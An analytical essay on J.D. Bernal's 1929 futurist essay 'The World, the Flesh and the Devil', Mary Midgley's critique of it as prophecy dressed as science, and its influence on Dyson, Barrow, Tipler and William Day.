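# Mary Midgley on J.D. Bernal's The World, the Flesh and the Devil

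## What Bernal forecast in 1929

*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), by J.D. Bernal, is a short essay on the far future of humanity. Bernal, then a 27-year-old physicist, predicted that people would move from the earth to artificial globes in space, replace their bodies with machinery, and link their brains into joint minds that outlive any single member. He thought that only a minority, led by scientists, might make the change while everyone else stayed on earth. Decades later, the British philosopher Mary Midgley criticized the essay as prophecy presented as science and connected it to the predictions of later physicists.

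John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) came from Ireland and made his name in X-ray crystallography, which works out how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays. He solved the structure of graphite in London in the 1920s, became a lecturer at Cambridge in 1927 and took a chair at Birkbeck College, London, in 1938 (Slingsby, Barnes and colleagues, 2021, *John Desmond Bernal*). In 1934 he took the X-ray photograph of a wet pepsin crystal that began protein crystallography. Rose and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, report that he joined the Communist Party in the 1920s and wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* "before and while he was becoming a Marxist".

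The essay came out in To-Day and To-Morrow, a British series of 110 small books about the future of subjects from war to sleep. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* traces the essay's title to medieval theology, where the world, the flesh and the devil are the three temptations of the Christian soul. London's *Daily Herald* covered the essay in February 1929 under the headline "NO MORE SEX!", which McCray (2015) quotes in *Worldly Devils*.

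Midgley (1919–2018) studied at Somerville College, Oxford, and made friends at the university with three other future philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. She taught at Newcastle from 1962 and published her first book, *Beast and Man*, at fifty-nine. Sixteen more followed, according to the obituary in the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Mary Midgley*. Much of her work criticises the habit of expecting science to do the job of a religion. Her 1990 Edinburgh lectures were on this theme and, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Mary Midgley*, became the book *Science as Salvation* (1992). She had already written about Bernal in *Evolution as a Religion* (Midgley, 1987), where she calls his essay "a remarkable Marxist utopia".

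### Two futures and three struggles

Bernal begins by separating the future people want from the future that will happen. He calls them the future of desire and the future of fate, and says human reason has never learnt to tell them apart. He sees wishful thinking in religion's promise of a paradise for the soul and in reformers' promise of a Utopia for the species. The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, is to take the accidents of the society one grew up in for part of the order of the universe, and so to picture the future as the present with improvements. He thinks wishes do most harm to forecasts of the near future, because the forecaster still cares about the people involved, while this habit does most harm to forecasts of the distant future.

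Bernal replaces both with a principle from the geologist Charles Lyell, that the present state of things and the forces at work in it already contain what comes next. A forecaster can guess where chemistry or surgery is heading but not how fast, and since the speed of each field affects the others, the uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks. Bernal therefore lets one field advance while everything else stands still, does the same for the next, and then combines the results, checking that each stage is consistent. Chemical control of life, for instance, presupposes very advanced chemical apparatus. He grants that an unforeseeable discovery may well change the whole course of events, but to stop for that reason would be to give up prediction altogether.

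Bernal picks three fields in which humans have long struggled: with matter and energy (the World), with the living body (the Flesh), and with their own desires, fears and stupidities (the Devil).

### The World

Bernal expected the first changes to be in materials. Chemists would build substances to a molecular design, and light fabrics would replace metal, eliminating the mines and furnaces it requires. Food would come from factories. People would be rich and have leisure, but they would still have only the surface of one planet to live on. Bernal expected rockets to take them beyond it, followed by a kind of sailing ship with acres of metal wings, which sunlight would push as far as the orbit of Neptune.

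Bernal wanted people to leave the earth more for energy than for exploration. Even if humanity used all the sunlight that reaches the earth, it would capture only one two-billionth of the sun's output. He thought people would need to live in space to capture more, and he described a home for them, a hollow globe about ten miles across. The builders would attach an asteroid about a hundred yards wide to a space vessel, hollow out the asteroid, and use the rubble for the first shell. In the finished globe, a thin transparent skin would let in sunlight and keep in air. Apparatus under the skin would turn the light into food or power. The next layer would hold stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon and be perhaps a quarter of a mile thick, followed by machinery to control the climate and recycle all waste.

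The inhabitants live weightless in the middle of each globe. Bernal calculates that an interior eight miles across gives as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above it, and his arithmetic is about right. He gives each globe twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants, who come and go freely and need hardly more government than the guests of a hotel. He concedes that they would be bored if human interests stayed as they are, but says those interests will change. He adds that scientists already live more in their work than in their neighbourhood, and that ancient Athens was small too.

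Globes multiply when their inhabitants build a new one against the outside of the old. As the number grows, the colonies compete for sunlight and raw material, until some adventurous colony sets out for another star, which its distant descendants reach after hundreds or thousands of years. After that, Bernal sees no reason for people to stop before they have colonized most of the universe of stars, or to leave the stars as they are. Stars waste their energy as fast as their bulk allows. He predicts that people will turn them into efficient heat engines, which could make the life of the universe many millions of millions of times longer than it would otherwise be.

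### The Flesh

Nobody could do all this with the present human body, and Bernal thought the body a poor instrument in any case. It would suit a mere animal, which uses its limbs to get food and its organs to turn the food into blood, but he thought people lived more and more by their minds. For a civilized worker, he writes, the limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in food and also need exercise to prevent disease. The work people do also calls for more senses than they have and more than two hands.

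Bernal thought better breeding would not solve the problem. Eugenics, the programme of improving human stock by selection, could at most bring out what the species already contains. Changing the hereditary material directly, which the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane favoured, would be slow, and its products would still be flesh and blood. Bernal preferred surgery. He pointed out that evolution adapts old parts to new uses, as when a piece of a fish's gut became a swimming bladder and then a lung. People, unlike evolution, can start afresh, and they have been adding foreign objects to themselves since an ape-like ancestor first picked up a stone. Clothes and spectacles are later examples. The decisive step, in his view, would be to put such objects inside living tissue.

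Bernal asks the reader to take what follows as a fable. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between losing his body and losing his life. Since the brain is what counts, surgeons keep it alive on its own. Bernal notes that somebody had already done this experiment on a dog. A brain without contact with the world might as well be dead, so the surgeons connect its nerves to electrical apparatus that carries messages in and out.

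The procedure begins as a rescue but later becomes the normal end of an ordinary life. A person starts out in an artificial womb and then spends sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the natural body, which Bernal calls the larval stage and gives over to dancing, poetry and love-making. A long and unpleasant operation follows, like an insect's chrysalis stage, and the person then learns to use the new organs. The result is what he calls the mechanized man, a human brain that machinery keeps alive in a case and connects to artificial senses and limbs. The case is a short, rigid cylinder in which the brain floats in fluid at an even temperature. An artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside the cylinder supply the brain with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that switches between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. The jointed arms, like those of a crustacean,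 range from very delicate to very strong. Other senses and limbs operate far away by remote control, and several people can share them, so most brains hardly need to move.

Bernal expected readers to find this creature monstrous, but defended it as the logical outcome of existing humanity. He accepted that in the early days a transformed man might well perform worse than a healthy one, though he would still be better off than a dead one. But he argued that the inherited body and mind must sooner or later hold back further development, which is why he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". He thought the mechanized man would continue evolution, despite appearing to break with it.

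### The compound mind

Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect one brain to another, by wire or radio. At first people would use the link to think together more efficiently. He expected the connections to become permanent later, so that several brains would work as one organism, which he called a compound mind. Its members would keep some individuality, because the connections inside each brain would stay denser than those between brains.

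A compound mind would escape two limits on human life, death and the isolation of each person from every other. A mechanized man would still die when his brain cells gave out, after three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. A compound mind would live on, barring catastrophe, because each ageing member would pass nearly all its memories and feelings to the common stock before it died, and a newer member would take its place. Members would share feelings and memories directly, and each would feel part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical member of a religious sect. Bernal calls this a state of ecstasy, in the literal sense of standing outside oneself. In time the members would divide the work and form a hierarchy. Their shared sense of time could stretch until they saw geological change as movement.

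Bernal then predicts that once people can make living matter, they will improve on it and use the improved kind for memory, reflexes and other lower functions of the brain. The brain itself will spread out into separate groups of cells that anyone can reach and repair. He maintains that replacing an organic cell with a synthetic one does not interrupt consciousness, so the replacement can continue until nothing of the original is left. The new life would then keep "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old". Finally, he imagines a humanity of scattered atoms that communicate by radiation and perhaps turn entirely into light. He stops there because he can see nothing beyond that.

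### The Devil

Bernal doubted that people would keep wanting the changes he forecast or stay clever enough to achieve them, and he thought human psychology the hardest of the three enemies. Scientists might become so specialised that they no longer understood one another, or there might be too few good minds to cope with nature's complexity. He worried more that people might stop wanting these changes. He took from Freud's psychology the idea that scientific and artistic work may draw on frustrated instinct. If a saner society satisfied the instincts directly, humanity might settle permanently into a life of eating, drinking, friendship, love-making and song. Bernal thought it more likely that people free of inner conflict would have more energy for understanding and remaking the universe, but he did not rule out the other outcome.

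Bernal also expected revulsion. Some people were already hostile to machinery, and he says most would feel far worse about even the milder of his changes. He writes of the distaste for altering the body, "I have felt it myself in imagining them." The mechanizers had won every contest so far because each change gave them more power, but a serious breakdown of industrial society could reverse that.

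Bernal was just as frank that nobody could tell beforehand how the surgery would affect the patient, because the human mind evolved with a body and would now have to function without one. The effects might wreck the organism or enormously enlarge its powers. He expected people to go ahead without finding out first, because they have always behaved that way. He could not say what would become of the sexual instincts, or whether compound minds would merge into a single intelligence or multiply and fight. He thought that even wiser beings would risk destroying themselves, because those who know more will want more and dare more.

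### Who goes and who stays

Weighing all this, Bernal gives his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance. His argument for odds that good starts from politics. He thinks human societies exist to feed people and keep them comfortable, and that this task was moving towards completion under either rationalized capitalism or Soviet planning, though stupidity might delay it for centuries. Once it was complete, some people might make thinking the purpose of their lives rather than a means of survival. But a new way of life seldom spreads to a whole species, just as most fish stayed in the sea when some moved onto land.

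He therefore takes seriously what he calls dimorphism, the biologist's word for a species that comes in two forms. One part of humanity would perfect ordinary human life, and the other would transform itself. Earlier aristocracies never split the species, because they differed from other people only on the surface and did not keep moving ahead. An aristocracy of scientists might split it, running the world as an efficient machine for food and comfort while also pursuing its own research. Bernal expects a "complete proletarian dictatorship" to come first, since no capitalist state would let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful. In a Soviet state safe from attack, the scientific institutions would begin by giving advice and gradually become the government. Psychology and physiology would give the rulers the means to keep the masses in "perfect docility under the appearance of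 perfect freedom". The scientists, and the technicians and experts who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, could then alter their bodies and leave for space. By the time the rest understood what had happened, it would be too late to interfere.

Bernal sees two obstacles to such a split. First, science depends on the rest of society for technical help, a growing number of routine workers and, above all, talent. Nobody can identify talent at birth, so science must keep educating and recruiting from the whole population. Second, scientists resemble everyone else outside their work, and the suggestion that they were founding a new species would shock them more than anyone. Even those who invent depth charges feel that they are serving humanity, and Bernal says a split is impossible as long as that feeling lasts. But he expects both obstacles to weaken with time, as scientists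 come to control large funds of their own and feel more loyalty to science than to any class or nation.

If humanity did split, there might not be room for both kinds on one planet, and the stronger would then reduce the numbers of the weaker in self-defence. A gentler alternative is for the old humanity to keep the earth while the new beings live in globes in space and look down on it with "a curious reverence". The world would become "a human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants never learn that they are there for observation and experiment. Bernal remarks that this prospect ought to please both sides, since the scientists would have their knowledge and the humanists their good life on earth. But he thinks it doesn't, because people do not really want a future they can work out for themselves. He ends by asking whether they will turn away from it or learn to desire it.

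### The foreword of 1968

Bernal returned to the essay in November 1968, after two strokes, in a foreword for a new edition. He was still attached to it as his first book, found in it the seeds of much of his later work, and thought it valid in its own right. Energy supplies had grown well beyond his predictions, and space rockets had become a reality. He counted the laser and the electronic computer as further triumphs of physics, but called the double helix of DNA the greatest discovery in all modern science. He still considered the chapter on the devil the most important, though he thought its Freudian language would probably not last. He thought the last two chapters, where he had combined his three lines of forecast and predicted the division of humanity, needed the most alteration. He hoped that the study of animal behaviour would help to correct them, though he could not say where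 it might lead.

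## Midgley's charge that the forecast is prophecy presented as science

Midgley criticized Bernal in two books, *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) and *Science as Salvation* (1992). She presented a short version of the first to the Science and Religion Forum in Oxford in March 1985, and *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, printed it in 1987. In that version she discusses Bernal in a single paragraph, to help explain a prediction in a later book by the molecular biologist William Day. Day predicted that a superior species, Omega Man, would no longer breed with ordinary humans. Midgley finds this prediction odd, and thinks it seemed plausible because of an older idea that scientists should form a separate caste and run the world. She uses Bernal as an example of that idea.

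Routledge's contents list for her second book includes a chapter called "Prophecies, Marxist and Anthropic". A 1992 editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, *Pork Pie in the Sky*, discusses the book and reprints some of Bernal's lines about colonizing the stars. It presents them as an example of what Midgley attacks, including a "reckless appetite for power", and groups Bernal with H.G. Wells, George Bernard Shaw, Nietzsche and J.B.S. Haldane.

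### Myth and faith

Midgley calls a story a myth because of its symbolic power, which she says is independent of whether the story is true. She calls evolution "the creation myth of our age" because it explains where people came from and so influences what they think they are, but she has no doubt that it happened. Calling Bernal's forecast a myth in this sense leaves open whether the globes and the compound minds will ever exist.

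Midgley uses "faith" to mean a sense of belonging to a larger whole whose aims give one's life its point, so that it can be right to make sacrifices for them. Beliefs about facts are secondary. She thinks a wartime recruit who gave his religion as "Marxist-Leninist-Dialectical-Materialist" answered sensibly, because he named what he lived by. A man who lives for golf differs because he has no system of thought to explain why golf should come first. Marxists have such a system, and so do people who draw their hopes from evolution. Bernal's essay draws on both Marxism and evolutionism, which Midgley calls the two great secular faiths of the day. She says both have acquired prophecies, heresy-hunts and a promised heaven.

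Bernal's book expresses a faith, in Midgley's sense, fairly openly. He compares the compound mind to a religious sect, and he thinks that once psychology has clarified religion, it will survive as "the expression of the desire that drives man through the universe". He also suggests that hope may decide whether an age creates anything.

Midgley would not criticize Bernal for this, because she thinks science needs faith too. Her example is the railway engineers George and Robert Stephenson, who believed in locomotives when many people did not. They tested their work at every step, and their backers could see what they were doing. She wants anyone who asks for faith in superhumans to offer similar grounds. Bernal has some for the rocket, and the experiment on a dog gives him a few for the isolated brain. He has none for the compound mind. His surgeons also work in the opposite way to the Stephensons,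 since they operate before anyone knows the effect on the patient's mind.

### The escalator

Midgley's argument starts from biology. Many people picture evolution as an escalator that carries life from dead matter through plants and animals to humanity, and then on to something higher. She traces this picture to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck and to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who made it popular. Spencer thought that a single law of growing variety governed minerals, organisms and societies alike, and one of his followers boasted that the theory ran "from gas to genius". Darwin distrusted such ideas and wrote that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". Natural selection explains how living things respond to particular surroundings, including why some species stay the same or lose abilities while others become more complex. Midgley compares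 the resulting pattern to a bush or a seaweed, with no top. Darwin's theory therefore doesn't imply that intelligence will keep rising or that something must come after humans.

Midgley claims that Bernal reshaped Spencer's picture of evolution, and his text gives her some support. He places the mechanized man "in the true tradition of a further evolution", but if evolution branches like a bush, no single line is the true one. He also ranks ways of life by their purpose. He says that just as some plants took up eating and became animals that live to eat, humans who now think in order to live may come to live in order to think.

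But much of the essay contradicts the escalator view of evolution. Bernal complains that biologists treat the mechanism of evolution as almost divine, when it is "only nature's way of achieving a shifting equilibrium with an environment". Darwin could have accepted that description. Bernal's comparison with the fish that stayed in the sea fits the image of evolution as a bush, not a ladder. He also allows that human development may reach a peak and stay there until some cosmic accident ends it, and that the peak may already have passed. Spencer announced progress as a law, whereas Bernal says he is making "the arbitrary assumption" that progress in each field will continue, so that he can see where it leads.

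Bernal shares Spencer's view of what counts as higher. He takes it as obvious that thinking is the valuable part of a human being and that the rest of the body serves it ("After all, it is brain that counts"). Midgley's complaint about Omega Man, that nobody explains why intelligence should come before every other human ideal, applies to Bernal even though his forecast does not rest on a law of ascent.

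The philosopher Anthony O'Hear (2020), in *Evolution as a Religion: Mary Midgley's Hopes and Fears*, argues that Midgley is too lenient with Darwin. She wants to clear him both of this kind of prophecy and of social Darwinism, the doctrine that competition should weed out weaker people. Her son David Midgley (2005), introducing *The Essential Mary Midgley*, restates her view that social Darwinism was mainly Spencer's work and contrary to what Darwin thought. O'Hear's evidence against this comes chiefly from *The Descent of Man*, including its closing summary, where Darwin says that humans, having risen to the top of the organic scale, may hope for "a still higher destiny in the distant future". Midgley's account of Darwin the man is therefore too favourable. She is still right that natural selection guarantees no ascent, whatever Darwin hoped. But the passage weakens her contrast between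 a sober Darwin and the dreamers who followed Spencer, because it shows that Darwin, much like Bernal in 1929, hoped for ascent without a law to support that hope.

### The authority of science

When Midgley complained to scientists about their colleagues' predictions, some replied that these appear in first or last chapters, which everyone knows not to take seriously. She found this defence strange. If the closing prophecy is a ritual, she argues, then scientists have taken up a habit they used to blame on religion. If it is there to sell the book, it is dishonest, and the general readers it is aimed at are the least able to check it. She recommends Plato's practice of telling a myth at the end, saying that it is a myth, and explaining how it bears on the argument. A scientist could also call the predictions science fiction, but would then have to stop claiming that they were science.

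Midgley argues in *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992) that this matters because scientists' authority with the public is largely moral. She thinks people associate science with facing a bleak world without false comfort and claiming no more than one knows. Because they do not expect superstition from a scientist, they fail to recognize it.

Midgley's complaint about last chapters doesn't fit Bernal well. His whole book is prophecy, and it came out in a series about the future, so readers had little reason to mistake it for a report of scientific results. He also calls the physiologist's story a fable, which is close to what Midgley asks for.

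Elsewhere, though, Bernal does claim scientific standing for his forecast. He asks how one can examine the future scientifically and speaks of a "science of the future". He concedes that such a science allows no observations or experiments, and that in other sciences verification soon follows a prediction. One could reasonably infer that no such science exists, but Bernal concludes that prediction is the one method left, and says that for the material world it is at first "almost a business of mathematics".

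Bernal's evidence gets thinner as the book goes on. In the chapter on materials he cites real laboratory work, including Victor Goldschmidt's model substances and a new alloy hard enough to work glass. A few pages later he suggests that a Professor Japolsky's "magneto-fugal waves", a kind of magnetic vortex ring, may already have solved space travel. His only support for the compound mind is the premise that surgeons can connect nerves to wires. The even chance he gives the whole scheme is no better supported. He promises to justify it from causes at work in the present, but the discussion of food, fish and aristocracies that follows, though sensible, provides no basis for a probability of one half.

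### What will happen and what ought to happen

Midgley thinks a prophet may offer both predictions and ideals but must keep them apart, because a prediction needs evidence, while an ideal needs reasons for valuing what it proposes. Writers in the tradition she associates with Wells use each to justify the other, arguing that people must work for the chosen future because it is coming anyway, and that it is sure to come because it is good. She compares this with Marxist writing and with the Gospel of Matthew, where things happen so that a prophecy may come true. She says that "a duty to produce the inevitable" is not a very satisfactory idea.

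Bernal could have agreed with all of that. He distinguishes the future of desire from the future of fate, much as she does, and calls desires "the most delusive guides" in scientific prediction. He even anticipates her diagnosis, fifty-six years before she published *Evolution as a Religion*, when he writes that, as religion gives way to science, the soul's paradise fades before "the Utopian future of the species". He also gives his scheme an even chance and describes several ways it could fail, so he cannot believe that it is inevitable.

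But he has trouble keeping to the distinction. On the first page he hopes that the scientist's desires and the course of events may "grow more and more into harmony". Later he weighs a future of simple pleasures against one in which people go on remaking the universe, and he favours the second, partly because it agrees with recent Freudian theory. He says this future would make the changes he has described "not only possible but almost necessary", since a sound intellectual humanity could never be content to go round in circles. He uses the word "sound" in place of an argument, since it makes anyone who would be content unsound by definition.

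The last sentence of the essay is the best evidence for Midgley's reading. Bernal asks whether people's knowledge of their new powers will be enough to change their desires "into the service of the future which they will have to bring about". Although he began by warning against wishful forecasts, he is now asking whether people can fit their wishes to his own forecast. He leaves the question open, but he words it as if the future were already fixed and desire had to serve it, which is what Midgley objects to.

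### Scientists as rulers

Midgley's 1987 paragraph is mostly about power. In her summary, Bernal expects life to become a little dull once the proletariat has triumphed and the state has withered away, and only the dimmer minds will put up with it. The scientists will therefore start something new and gradually become the government, and in the end they "would emerge as a new species and leave humanity behind". Midgley objects that training in physical science does not make anyone an administrator. She also suspects that "science" in such schemes means belonging to a club and has little to do with any method of inquiry.

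Midgley's version of Bernal is in places more extreme than his text. Bernal writes that an aristocracy of scientific intelligence "may" give rise to new developments and that experts "may" run the world, but in her version they would. In his account, the scientific institutions become the state, rather than the state withering away, and he expects scientists to be driven by curiosity and loyalty to science, not boredom. Midgley also speaks of a hereditary caste, though Bernal points out that scientists have never been one and that science recruits from the whole population.

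When Midgley quotes Bernal on a new species, she leaves out his opening words, "From one point of view". She also omits the second half of the sentence, which gives another point of view, in which "the humanity that counts" changes all together and leaves behind "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". Her cuts make Bernal sound more definite than he was, but they also hide the much more contemptuous half of his sentence.

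Midgley reads Bernal correctly on rule by experts. His scientists become the government and run their largest experiments without consulting anyone outside. He knew that psychological methods for keeping the masses docile alarmed people, including Bertrand Russell, who was appalled at the thought of existing rulers having them. Bernal answers that those rulers could not keep such tools, because they would grow inefficient and be overthrown by the clever people they had shut out. Only scientists could make the arrangement last, and even they would decline into an ordinary aristocracy unless they kept extending their power over nature. This argument is only about whether the regime would be stable. Apart from a hope that private interest will broaden to include some thought for humanity, Bernal gives no reason to expect scientists to govern well, and he never suggests that the governed should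 have a say.

It is less clear whether Bernal flatters his own profession. He calls the modern scientist "a primitive savage" who hunts alone or in small parties, and the people who will leave for space "fanatical but useful". He also says that scientists do not control where science goes. These are not compliments, but in his forecast the same people govern the earth and then the stars.

### The passage about the stars

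The editorial in *Philosophy* quotes Bernal as saying that people will invade the stars and organize them for their own purposes. After an ellipsis, he says that the stars "cannot be allowed to continue in their own way" but will become heat engines. After another ellipsis, he promises that the universe will last far longer.

Bernal's original is milder than the quotation. Before mentioning the heat engines, he allows that people may one day have no use for energy and care about stars only as a spectacle, though he thinks it more probable that they will still need energy and turn the stars into engines. The quotation also has "own way" where Bernal wrote "old way", and its second ellipsis replaces a sentence admitting that the second law of thermodynamics, by which usable energy runs down, may always prevail in the end. These changes make him seem to resent the stars for their independence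 and to promise a future without limit.

It is unclear whether Midgley or the editorialist made the cuts. The physicists Barrow and Tipler, in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), quote the sentence on the second law in full and leave out the heat engines, so the shortened version did not come from their quotation. The omissions matter more for Bernal's reputation as a careful forecaster than for the charge about power, because the editorial quotes his line about invading the stars in full.

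### How readers received *Science as Salvation*

Most reviewers liked the book. The notices that Routledge prints are all favourable, but the publisher selected them. The reviewer for *New Scientist* thought its precision made it better than most serious critiques of science, and Steven Rose wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that many admired Midgley's critical pen and some feared it. The theologian James Gustafson (1993), in *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*, called the book learned, deep and witty. His one substantial reservation was that the physicist Freeman Dyson is more candid about speculating than Midgley suggests. Dyson had written that in looking to the future he gave up "any pretext of being scientifically respectable". A defender of Bernal could make the same complaint and point to the fable.

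The editorialist in *Philosophy* predicted that people would call Midgley anti-scientific, and suggested she reply that her questions are moral and philosophical questions about science, which no experiment can settle. *Fighting Straw Men*, an article on the website Butterflies and Wheels, later accused her of a "passion for science's defamation" and compared her language to that of creationists. This is hard to reconcile with what she wrote. On the opening page of *Science As Salvation*, Midgley (1992) says that the idea of reaching salvation through science is "by no means nonsense". The founders of modern science saw studying nature as a way of honouring the God who made it, and so as part of the purpose of human life. Later thinkers pushed God into the background but still gave science that role. In an article of the same year, Midgley identifies three things in the modern myth: wonder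 at the natural world, an inflated idea of what science can explain, and a groundless hope of endless improvement. She rejects the last two and calls the wonder a real part of "our salvation".

O'Hear remarks that Midgley's own picture of nature, which stresses wholes over parts, has religious overtones too. She has less reason than most philosophers to be embarrassed by this, since she calls myth-making "a vital human function" and thinks everybody needs some picture of the world as a whole. But that view limits her case against Bernal, because she can criticize what he claimed on behalf of his faith and what it led him to accept, but not the fact that he had one.

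She also had some respect for scientists of his type. Her 1992 article says that the biologist C.H. Waddington, writing during the Second World War, wanted science to supply a whole way of life and was willing to take on the large questions this raised. "So were the Marxist polymaths", she adds, naming Bernal, Haldane and the biochemist Joseph Needham. She thinks their conversation could have gone further if other scientists, encouraged by the philosopher Karl Popper, had not declared it all unscientific. The next generation learned to keep large questions out of science, and she believes the wilder prophecies of the 1970s and 1980s were partly a reaction to that discipline. This cannot explain Bernal's prophecy, because he wrote it before that change, when she thinks scientists were most open to such questions.

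## The line from Bernal to Dyson, Tipler and later transhumanists

Midgley counted Bernal among the intellectual ancestors of physicists who made similar predictions in the 1970s and 1980s. Gustafson notes that she wrote mainly about biologists in *Evolution as a Religion* and about physicists in *Science as Salvation*. *Science as Salvation* has one chapter on Freeman Dyson and another called "The Anthropic Synthesis". Several of these writers said they had read Bernal, and Dyson gave a lecture about him. Similar ideas alone would not prove that Bernal influenced them, since two people can think of space colonies independently.

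### Dyson's Bernal Lecture

Dyson was a British-born physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In May 1972, the year after Bernal's death, he gave the Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College under the same title as Bernal's essay. He said that his ideas were "deeply influenced" by Bernal and that astonishingly little in the book had proved wrong. He kept Bernal's three enemies, the floating colonies and the possible split of humanity into two species. By 1979, in *Disturbing the Universe*, he was imagining "a million species spreading through the galaxy".

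Dyson proposed different technology from Bernal's because molecular biology had developed since 1929, and he expected engineers to design living things as they had once designed machines. He thought comets would make better homes than planets, because there are probably billions of them and they contain water, carbon and nitrogen. He thought specially bred trees could supply the warmth and air that comets lack. Gravity on a comet ten miles across is so weak that a tree could grow for hundreds of miles. Its leaves would use small mirrors to concentrate the faint sunlight, and it would send oxygen down to its roots, where people would live. Closer to the sun, machines that copy themselves would build the free-floating cities that Bernal had imagined.

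Dyson also changed the politics. Bernal's scientists govern the earth and then leave it. Dyson conceded the inner solar system to bureaucracies and hoped that small groups on the comets would live beyond the reach of any government. McCray's *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* quotes Dyson telling Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who promoted large space colonies, that O'Neill's communities had "a bureaucratic quality which repels me".

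In 1972 Dyson, Bernal's most devoted reader, disagreed with him openly only about the Devil. He thought Bernal relied on socialist organization and applied psychology, whereas he himself relied on the courage, unselfishness and common sense that had brought the Pilgrims to Massachusetts. He wanted people to keep these qualities intact for centuries and saw strong arguments for a hundred-year moratorium on altering human genes, so he was much less willing than Bernal to remake human beings.

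Dyson's summary of the essay is gentler than the original. It covers the union of brain and machine but omits the compound mind, and it describes the two kinds of humanity separating but leaves out the human zoo. Dyson's account is also more confident, since Bernal gave his scheme an even chance, whereas Dyson writes of measures that Bernal "prescribed" and of his faith that reason would win. Someone who met Bernal through Dyson would find a book much closer to the creed that Midgley describes.

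### Stapledon, Barrow and Tipler

Much earlier, in the preface to *Star Maker*, a novel about the history of the universe, Olaf Stapledon (1937) credited Bernal's "fascinating little book" with suggesting certain ideas about artificial planets. This link does not depend on Midgley, and it shows that Bernal's ideas were entering science fiction within eight years of the book's publication.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, suggests that influence also ran from Stapledon to Bernal. He names Bernal as one of the scientists whose imagination Stapledon's *Last and First Men* captured. The novel came out in 1930, a year after Bernal's essay, so it cannot have shaped the essay.

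Bernal had less influence on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. According to *Pork Pie in the Sky*, Barrow and Tipler acknowledge his influence, and they quote his sentence on the second law of thermodynamics. But they took the main parts of their scheme from other people, and it could probably have existed without Bernal. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-reproducing machine is possible in theory, and their space colonies come from O'Neill. Ćirković traces Tipler's Omega Point to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who invented the term.

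### Omega Man

The link to William Day is weaker still. Day ended a 1979 book on the chemical origins of life by predicting that humanity would divide into types with different mental abilities and then into separate species. One of these, Omega Man, would understand dimensions that people can only imagine as supernatural. Day thought the great steps in evolution had been coming at ever shorter intervals, so the next might take fewer than 10,000 years. Ordinary evolution is too slow for that, so he concluded of Omega Man that "Man will make him."

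Midgley found Day's argument about intervals amazingly thin and thought his confidence really came from a wish for evolution to continue upward. She claims only that Bernal's version of evolution "bears some relation to Day's", and the likeness she points to is the separate caste.

There are closer resemblances between Day and Bernal than the one Midgley chose. Day thought that Omega Man might arise "in union with others, or with mechanical amplification", which recalls both Bernal's compound mind and his mechanized man. But nothing in her account indicates that Day had read Bernal, and by 1979 he could have found such ideas in many science-fiction novels.

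### Dyson's life without end

The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. Dyson replied that nobody can calculate the universe's distant future in detail without including what life and intelligence might do to it. In *Time Without End*, published in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Dyson (1979) therefore asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling.

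Dyson assumed that a living thing could be copied into a colder form that has the same experiences more slowly. Under his scaling law, the speed of thought is proportional to temperature, and the power needed is proportional to temperature squared. A creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy. If the temperature falls at a suitable rate, an endless series of thoughts uses a finite amount of energy in total.

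Waste heat complicates this. As a creature cools, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution is for the creature to hibernate, staying awake for a share of the time that falls in proportion to its temperature and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps. If the temperature T falls with time t as t^(−2/5), the total amount of thinking, which depends on the sum of T² over time, grows without limit, while the total energy used, which depends on the sum of T³, stays finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could last for ever on about as much energy as the sun gives out in eight hours.

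Midgley describes Dyson's proposal as a way of dodging the second law of thermodynamics by turning our descendants into computer programs that run on cosmic dust, as in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. She wonders what they would do with all that time, and suggests that they might do mathematics and talk quietly about it to each other. The joke is fair, because Dyson's calculation shows that thinking would continue, but not that there would be anything worth thinking about. Calling our descendants "computer programs" is less fair, because Dyson assumes that life depends on how matter is organized and not on which matter it is, and a mind could meet that condition without being a program.

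The scheme has a more serious problem in physics. In *Scientific Eschatology*, Noyes and Lindesay (2005) note that Dyson's most optimistic case requires an open universe as well as this assumption about life, and stress the importance of a positive cosmological constant, a term in the equations that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Astronomers found evidence of such acceleration in 1998. If it continues for ever, space never cools below a tiny fixed temperature, so life cannot keep reducing the energy each thought requires.

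Dyson's preferences also affected which universe he studied. Prospect's *The science of eternity* reports that he would not consider a universe that collapses again because it gave him "a feeling of claustrophobia". Bernal had warned forecasters about this kind of preference.

### The Omega Point

Barrow and Tipler's theory required the universe to collapse. They also thought that intelligent life probably exists nowhere else in the Galaxy, because otherwise it would already have reached the solar system. In their account, the future of intelligent life therefore depended on humanity's descendants.

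Barrow and Tipler's explorers are von Neumann probes, spacecraft with human-level intelligence that reach another star system, build copies of themselves from asteroids and send these on. They estimate that the probes could explore the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. Rockets of the 1980s would be fast enough. Three slow probes, enough to make total failure very unlikely, would cost about 30 billion dollars, roughly the price of the Apollo programme. The probes could also carry human genetic information, create people when they arrive and have robots raise them.

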